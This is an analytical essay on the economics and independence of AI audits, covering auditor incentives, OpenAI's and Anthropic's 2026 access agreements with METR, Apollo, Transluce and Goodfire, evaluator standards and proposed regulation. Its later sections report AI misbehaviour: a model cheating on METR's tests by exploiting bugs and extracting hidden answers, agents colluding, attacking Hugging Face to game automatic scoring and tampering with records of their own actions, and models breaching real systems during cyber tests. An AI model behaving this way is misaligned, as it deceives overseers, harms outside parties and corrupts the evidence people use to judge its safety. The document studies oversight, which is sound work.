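Mortgage ratings tested reputation on a much larger scale. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. Most investors could not examine the loans and relied on a grade from an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's. The selling bank paid for the grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that rating complex products like these brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, up from 33% in 2000.

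Credit rating agencies' grades for mortgage securities looked right for years because house prices were rising. A borrower who couldn't pay could usually sell the house or take out a new loan, so even badly chosen loans seldom caused losses. A careless agency would have had much the same record in 2005 as a careful one. The agencies began to downgrade these securities in large numbers only in the summer of 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

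When the result did arrive, investors learned less from it about individual agencies than one might expect. The main agencies had given similar grades to similar securities and were wrong at the same time, and each could say that hardly anybody had foreseen a nationwide fall in house prices. An investor who had lost faith in one agency had no obviously better alternative. Many investors also still needed the grades to satisfy rules about which bonds they could hold.

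The most visible penalties came from governments, years after the financial crisis. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle American claims about its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. They are still the two largest rating agencies. This history fits the models in which reputation fails to keep agencies careful when complex products become a big source of income. It doesn't prove them, because lax ratings and honest mistakes about house prices would both have led to a wave of downgrades.

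### Certificates that nobody has to buy

The case for leaving auditors to the market rests partly on how common voluntary certification is. Jamal and Sunder (2011), in *Unregulated Markets for Audit Services*, looked for certifiers of 817 kinds of goods drawn from eBay and American price statistics. For 91%, they found experts who apply written standards. Only four items, including tattoos and parking, had no certification or rating of any kind.

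This shows that people want certificates, but it doesn't show that the certificates are accurate. One website in the study sold opinions on collectibles from 128 experts for as little as $9.95. Of these experts, 39% said they had professional accreditation, and 79% said they also ran a business in the goods they judged.

Jamal and Sunder's better evidence on quality comes from privacy seals, which websites displayed to show that they handled visitors' data properly. Accountants' associations in the United States and Canada launched a seal called WebTrust in 1997, expecting the profession's reputation to sell it, but it failed. Cheaper rivals that didn't use accountants took the market. The main one was TRUSTe, which had 2,000 clients by the summer of 2001.

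Jamal, Sunder and a colleague compared how clients behaved by using a program to visit their websites and record the cookies they used (small files that let a site recognise a visitor). They focused on cookies that advertisers place to follow people from site to site. Among busy sites with a seal from TRUSTe or its rival BBB Online, 97% of those that allowed such cookies disclosed them. None of the 20 WebTrust clients they checked disclosed them, and WebTrust's rules did not require it. Jamal and Sunder conclude that the amateurs, TRUSTe and BBB Online, set a higher standard than WebTrust.

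The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the first group came from the most popular sites on the internet and the WebTrust clients were drawn at random. Careful companies may also have been more likely to buy a seal. But this market could reward good work mainly because anyone with a simple program could check it. The result was worse where nobody could check. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly rechecks of clients in more than 1,000 cases, and the company settled.

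The market for grading baseball cards has worked better. Collectors pay companies to grade the condition of their cards, and Jamal and Sunder count 23 companies that compete to do so. The largest, PSA, gives its top grade to about 10% of cards. Its main rival, Beckett, gives its top grade to fewer than 0.1% and publishes the distribution of its grades to prove it. Although the card's owner pays for the grading, strictness attracts customers because buyers are more impressed by a top grade that few cards receive.

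A trading card's owner can check its grade by sending it to another grader, and a buyer can inspect its corners. AI audit opinions can't be verified this way, but auditors could still follow the card grader Beckett and publish how often they give each result. Readers would then at least notice an auditor that has never failed anyone. A high pass rate wouldn't prove that an auditor is lenient, though, since a strict auditor may attract only developers who expect to do well.

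### What made a failure costly

| Market | Who usually pays | When failures appear | How clearly they point to the auditor | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audits | The audited company | Seldom, often after years | Clearly, once investigators see the auditor's files | Andersen collapsed after its indictment |
| Blockchain code | The developer | Mostly within six months | Often clearly, if the auditor reviewed the faulty code | A loss of about a fifth of market share, perhaps for only a few months |
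| Mortgage ratings | The bank selling the security | After a boom ends, all at once | Poorly, because the agencies failed together | Large settlements, but the same agencies still lead |
| Privacy seals and card grades | The website or the card's owner | As soon as anyone looks | Clearly, for anything a buyer can inspect | WebTrust lost to rivals; Beckett gained by being strict |

The seller pays the auditor in all four markets, so who pays can't by itself explain why auditors fared so differently. How easily buyers can spot a bad audit seems to matter more. Beckett profits from strictness because buyers can examine the cards, while the rating agencies could be lax for years because rising house prices hid the bad loans.

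Thefts expose faults in blockchain code faster than bad financial audits usually come to light, yet the leading auditors' reputations may have recovered within months. Besides quick results, users need to be able to tell whether a theft reflects bad work or bad luck, and they need a better auditor to switch to.

None of this evidence shows whether auditors' reputations are accurate, and more data of the same kind would not help. A fall in market share or deposits shows only that people reacted to bad news. To test accuracy, researchers would need to compare reputations with an independent measure of skill, such as back-checks, using audits in which the auditor and client did not choose each other. The Gujarat trial came close to this by assigning auditors at random, and a regulator could do the same for some audits in any of these markets.

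## Who audits AI companies, who pays and who decides what is published

No regulator assigns auditors to the leading American AI developers. The developers choose their own, as sellers did in the markets described in the last section. But this market is unusual because several of the best-known auditors refuse money from the developers they audit. They still need developers to give them access to unreleased models, internal records and the staff who know where the problems are, and permission to publish what they find. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each made agreements about how much access their auditors would get and how much they could publish.

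### Auditors who refuse fees and auditors who live on them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how well developers control them. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. It does accept model access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would harm that work as well as the audits.

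METR is funded by donations. In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months. That would pay for roughly 120 to 240 of the most basic audits, by Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate. METR spends its money on many other things too, but lack of access probably limits an auditor of its standing more than lack of money does.

It has sometimes tested models without the developer's involvement, as it did in early 2025 with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. An auditor that works this way can publish a harsh report without risking its access, but it can examine only what the public can use.

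Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its current work at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, is more commercial. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

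Other firms get their income from fees. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and many smaller firms serve companies that want to use AI in products such as cars or insurance. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws on interviews with people at three of these firms. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, said that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that nothing visible from outside shows whether a firm can do the work. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said that being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible at present. She also said that she works with the client in every engagement to define good performance.

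Three interviews are a small sample, and established firms might gain from accreditation rules that kept out new rivals. Even so, the interviewees are admitting weaknesses in the service they sell. Chowdhury's remark also points to a kind of influence that the models of client payment leave out. A client who helps write the test can make a clean opinion more likely, even if the auditor reports the result honestly. Because each client gets a different test, readers also can't compare the results of different clients.

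An auditor that refuses fees can still lose future access by reporting a problem. The developer can decline to renew access without explaining why, and an auditor that donors support because it sees inside the leading companies could then lose its donors too. In McLennan and Park's model, the prospect of business from other clients kept the auditor honest, but here the developer under audit controls much of what the auditor hopes to receive.

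### What OpenAI promised in September and signed in November

In September 2026, after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

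Apollo Research specialises in testing whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are specific enough for later evidence to contradict them. For example, if someone finds a record of an attempt in OpenAI's logs, readers will know that the third claim was false and can ask whether Apollo had access to that record.

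Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent this behaviour. That experience should help it find problems, but an auditor that helped test a method may be slow to conclude that it failed. The earlier joint work did, however, produce unflattering results, including evidence that models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users ask for as training progresses.

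METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, that this assessment is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. Mother Jones reports that METR had written in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of employees studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, will go ahead only if the two sides agree on what it will cover.

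Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to check whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults are any good. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of its results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. That seems right from the public's point of view, since helping a company fix its models is useful but is a different job from auditing.

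Each member of Transluce's audit team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for screening, but Transluce still knows that the company it audits has to accept its staff.

The auditors' access to OpenAI's employees is narrower still. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot use this route to report a skipped safety test in confidence. Yet employees are among the people most likely to expose hidden failures, and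 both reputation and vigilant payments depend on those failures being exposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

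What employees say also reaches the public only through a filter. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. There is a fair reason for such a rule, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an audit report would look like a finding. But a reader will struggle to interpret a refusal. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a statement was damaging, and that OpenAI would refuse to confirm 80% of damaging statements and 40% of harmless ones, the latter for reasons of confidentiality. A refusal then raises the chance that the statement was damaging to

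(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46.

This is enough to cause suspicion, but too little for readers to know what happened. OpenAI's refusals would be much more informative if it hardly ever refused harmless requests. It could therefore make the rule less harmful to the auditor's readers by confirming everything it safely can.

OpenAI can also remove material from the reports. Transluce must show OpenAI its report in advance, and OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company. Apollo's terms restrict OpenAI somewhat more, since it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both auditors can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

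Transluce also may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. This introduces an abstraction error into the public report, because the internal model may be the riskier one. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, so it does not have to rely on the managers it is assessing to resolve them. The public has to rely on the committee to act on the full report.

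Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is one good way to show its limits. If several auditors did the same, readers could compare what different developers refused without seeing anything confidential.

OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access, but have not settled the details. The prospect of wider access could make Transluce reluctant to upset OpenAI during the first assessment. Fixing the terms of the second assessment before the first began would have removed that pressure.

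The agreements fall short of the September promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He is one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He may therefore have a grievance, but he also knows more than most critics about how these arrangements work. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the remaining employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an auditor.

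The pilots still go further than ordinary testing before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Those tests were mostly meant to find out what the models could do. Apollo and METR will now see training records, which may show them why a model misbehaves as well as whether it does.

### What Anthropic gave METR

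Anthropic came closer to its own pledge. On 15 October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

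Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach, with a list of approved employees.

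| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has selected | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
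| What the auditor can say about redactions | Can dispute them publicly | Can explain their effect | Can say whether they affected its conclusions |

METR had less freedom to publish under its earlier terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers then approved which non-public facts it could disclose in the public one. Under the October agreement, METR can publish any information outside the categories that Anthropic named in advance. Setting the categories beforehand matters because a company that has already read an embarrassing finding is tempted to claim that it is confidential.

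Only METR has these rights so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The top tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

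A company may reasonably want to see whether an outside group can protect secrets before sharing more with it. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in 2026, although the key only worked for public models. But SecureBio has to satisfy Anthropic to be promoted, even though it is the evaluator that most needs the freedom to displease the company. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by promising to base promotion on published criteria unrelated to the evaluator's findings, such as how well it handled confidential material.

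Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. The final terms were therefore negotiated, and METR was in a strong position. It does not need a fee, it has other work, and a company that had publicly promised independent scrutiny would have looked bad if METR had withdrawn. A small commercial auditor that needed the income could hardly have held out for the same rights.

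Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But regulators choose those inspectors, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and offered it access voluntarily. The agreement greatly improves the terms for publication and somewhat improves access, but Anthropic still chooses the auditor and decides whether to renew.

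### The evaluators' own rules

Auditors have also tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. Transluce will use the checklist to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

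AEF-1 mainly changes disclosure. It cannot make developers grant access or stop them from choosing a friendlier auditor next time. But a published checklist lets readers discount an opinion reached under bad conditions, and it gives auditors a common set of terms to bargain for. If every respected auditor insists on those terms, a developer gains less by switching auditors.

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the conditions are far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once. An evaluator who left the developer last month, recently consulted for it or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually also ask about earlier ties. PNAS, for instance, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

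Bak-Coleman gives examples from published work. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another had recently left OpenAI before contributing to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention it. For the first case, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. That speaks well of METR, but the rules should require such disclosures rather than depend on auditors to volunteer them.

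Bak-Coleman also objects that the ban on control covers only the developer under assessment, so a competitor could control the evaluator as long as it disclosed its stake. His example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in April 2025 and which now works inside OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. A rival's investment might make an assessor harsher instead of more lenient. The investment is still a conflict of interest, because OpenAI could cite it to dismiss an accurate warning.

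Bak-Coleman's remaining criticisms concern ties that a checklist would not easily catch, such as siblings' shares, donors' investments and the hope of being invited back. In his earlier paper, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces the money and staff of the forum's members. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all of them. He asks how readers would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assess oil companies.

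METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but this only partly addresses concerns about conflicts of interest, since a donor may own shares in one. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials defend auditors' industry ties on more practical grounds, saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Bak-Coleman would exclude some of the people most likely to be competent, or at least have their ties disclosed. A strict conflict-of-interest rule does not ensure competence, since an auditor with no industry ties could satisfy it without knowing how to test a model.

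Disclosure is the easier remedy for conflicts of interest, and the case for it is strong. An auditor can report with little effort that a team member left OpenAI four months ago, and readers can then decide whether it matters. Disclosure seems too weak if a team member receives a job offer from the company during the assessment, and the auditor should probably take that person off the team. A larger pool of trained people would make such exclusions easier, but nobody can create one quickly.

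Some critics also expect evaluators to exaggerate danger because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. An auditor whose donors fear AI and whose colleagues own shares in AI companies may feel pressure both to overstate risk and to understate it. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out, and readers who cannot verify the audit opinion cannot measure either one.

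### Accords, registers and licences

The rules governments have proposed differ mostly in whether anyone other than the developer can punish a bad auditor. The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. OpenAI presents its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz finds the claim plausible. If he is right, a company can keep its promise by using auditors it selected, who work on questions it agreed to and publish only what it allows. The accord may raise demand for audits, but it does not change an auditor's reasons to be lenient.

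California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The register would mainly affect penalties, because a dishonest auditor would have something to lose. Clients could also look up an auditor before hiring one. Enrolment would not show that an auditor does good work, and complaints need somebody who knows what went wrong, usually an employee of the auditor or of the client.

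SB 813, introduced in the same year, originally would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This legal protection was meant to encourage developers to seek audits. It could also have recreated the problem of ratings that investors wanted for regulatory reasons, because a developer that only wants the protection will look for the body that grants it most easily.

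Raji, Xu and colleagues made an older proposal in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). After comparing audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, they suggested a national system for reporting AI incidents and a public board to accredit and oversee auditors. They warned that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers to account unless the institutions around them were carefully designed. Of the ideas here, an oversight board could change the most incentives at once. With enough legal power and skilled staff, it could assign auditors, guarantee their access, repeat some of their tests and remove those who did poor work.

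Miles Brundage's institute AVERI has placed more hope in demand from buyers. It launched with $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could use audits to price its policies. Brundage and his co-authors propose four assurance levels, which would let such buyers specify how thorough an audit they want. The highest level is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between states.

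The levels would also help readers interpret the November agreements. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI, with internal records and some interviews, look more like the second level than the first. Transluce's six weeks are close to the length of a first-level audit, though Transluce sees more than a first-level auditor normally would. Labeling audits by level would make it harder for a developer to describe a brief look at one model as an independent audit of the company, but it wouldn't change any auditor's pay or access.

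Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover companies that rely heavily on AI. "Insurance moves fast," he told Fortune. But insurers learn slowly about rare harms, and they might exclude catastrophes from their policies.

### Would licensed auditors compete to be lenient?

The sharpest disagreement is over government-licensed private auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants the government to set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations. Developers could choose to seek certification from one of these organisations in return for some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman hopes this would "insulate the facts" about AI from political fights over what to do about them. Fathom also expects shared standards and accreditation to help clients find qualified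 auditors, which they now do mostly through reputation and personal networks.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues that developers would pick the quickest and cheapest verifier. His main example is the rating agencies before 2008, which also had government certification, but this did not stop banks from shopping around for better ratings. He also mentions the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of just $745,000. He doubts that pressure from buyers would correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire safety because they would suffer from a fire, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it.

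Freedman's main safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. It works like a vigilant incentive, so it depends on missed failures coming to light. Suppose the licence is worth 20 in future profits and going easy on a few clients would bring in an extra 3 now. If the government were certain to notice and revoke the licence next year, the loss would be worth about 18 today, counting money next year at 90% of its present value. If there is only a one in five chance that anyone notices, and it takes ten years, the expected loss is

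0.2 × 20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.4,

and leniency pays. Scholl argues that this is how it went for the rating agencies, whose penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival.

Scholl's conclusion that verifiers would always prefer speed and low cost is too strong, as Underwriters Laboratories and strict baseball card graders show. Competition rewards strictness when the people who rely on a certificate can recognise good work and insist on it. His prediction is therefore most convincing for audit opinions about rare disasters, where nobody can recognise good work, and least convincing for claims that a second team could test within a few weeks.

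Scholl considers random assignment as a remedy but thinks it would conflict with Freedman's plan, because verifiers who don't compete for clients would have no incentive to invent better tests. The Gujarat trial, which combined random assignment with a bonus for accuracy, suggests a way to avoid this conflict. A licensing body could assign AI verifiers at random and pay extra for accurate measurements, or for a new test that reveals a fault others can reproduce. Verifiers would then compete to impress the licensing body instead of the developer.

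This would cost more than Freedman's plan, and the licensing body would need enough technical skill to judge whether a test is good. It would also have to work with a handful of developers, each of which might object to giving an unfamiliar auditor access to confidential information. Anthropic has given six outsiders access to its internal systems, but it chose them itself, and no leading American developer has yet agreed to accept an auditor chosen by someone else.

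## What public results have shown about AI audits so far

For most AI audits, no later result has shown whether the auditor was right. A few cases from 2026 come closer to showing this. Some revealed whether a claim was true, some whether a competent auditor could have known the answer, and several revealed neither.

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment and used methods that the tasks did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

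The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR published all three figures and wrote that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. This honest "I don't know" is more convincing than the bare statement in Backus and Little's model because readers can see the reason for it. An auditor who missed the cheating might have reported over 270 hours without a warning, and one who cared only about looking certain could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. Noticing the cheating takes some skill, but anyone with the logs can then confirm it. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, also wants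 evaluators to actively search for cheating.

The question may still have been answerable, even though METR was uncertain. Finding out would require another team to test the same version of Sol on tasks that are harder to cheat on.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion relies on facts the report leaves out. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since the missing facts may be commercially sensitive. But to the extent that METR relied on unpublished scores, readers can't check its conclusion as they can examine its three estimates.

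### The attack on Hugging Face

Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected and reported this. In its June post, METR cautiously took that as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It gave some of the credit to OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use.

About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

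OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, most of them apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

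The attack counts against METR's reassurance but doesn't refute it. METR had praised the monitoring of models in internal use, whereas these agents were taking a test. Most of them also ran on an unreleased model that METR's June evaluation did not cover. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the full report, puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. METR had also warned in June that testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

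Greenblatt mentions that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the behaviour had started before METR published its opinion. Whether METR could have known better depends on whether OpenAI had noticed those boards by June and had told METR about them. The investigation could not settle this because its agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards and the earlier incidents in training. The best public evidence about OpenAI's monitoring is the company's admission, quoted by Forlini, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The admission is fairly credible because it makes OpenAI look worse.

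### Six days and a thousand pages

The investigation is itself an outside assessment that readers can't easily check, because OpenAI gave the transcripts only to the investigators. But its schedule is good evidence of how long such work takes. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report both times.

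In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had badly wrong at the start. For example, she had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The team discovered only on its second-to-last day how hard the agents had tried to manipulate the records of their own actions, and until the third visit it had mistaken one agent's name for a stage in a project. The same team would have published a much poorer account after two days, so missing something in a short investigation is weak evidence of incompetence.

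Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of their around 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators corrected these errors but expect that others remain, and they cannot rule out that the agents deliberately misled them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

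Some of the findings deserve more confidence than others. To check how complete their data were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A second team with the same data could repeat that check in a reasonable time, but repeating the analysis of the agents' motives would be much harder, because it depends on long transcripts that people could read only in part. The computing alone used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

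### Weeks without an incident

An auditor may also cite the absence of public failures as evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

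In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had accessed outsiders' systems during a test in January, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. This doesn't contradict METR's opinion, which concerned catastrophes and relied on the record of the released version. But the incident went undiscovered for about seven months, so a few weeks without a known incident may be weak evidence of safety.

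Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has caused some serious incident, and that only one incident in five comes to light within two months. After two months without news, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

### The breaches during Irregular's tests

Anthropic found the January incident during a search that had already uncovered three others. Those three took place in tests run with Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks to measure how well AI models can hack. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

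Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access, when in fact they did. Everyone involved believed the test environment was closed, so the mistaken opinion was about the test rather than a model.

A competent team could have found the open internet connection. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the logs would have helped. When it started looking on 23 July, it found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The open connection was in effect an accidental test of whether anyone would notice a fault, and both Irregular and its clients missed it for about three months.

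Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the fault. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Testing the connection would have been far quicker.

It is less clear who was to blame, because every detailed account comes from a company that blame could harm. Semafor reports that the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, and OpenAI uses the same word. A developer looks better if readers blame the test environment instead of the model. Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and promised to approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

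Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for one part of the problem, a fictional company name that matched a real website. It proposes clearer communication with clients about how each test works, which implies that the clients contributed to the confusion. It also says that clients typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

Accounts of Anthropic's later, fuller assessment also differ. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes it as contradicting the July explanation, while The Next Web still gives the misconfiguration as the cause. Anthropic has discussed an independent review with METR, and such a review could help settle the matter.

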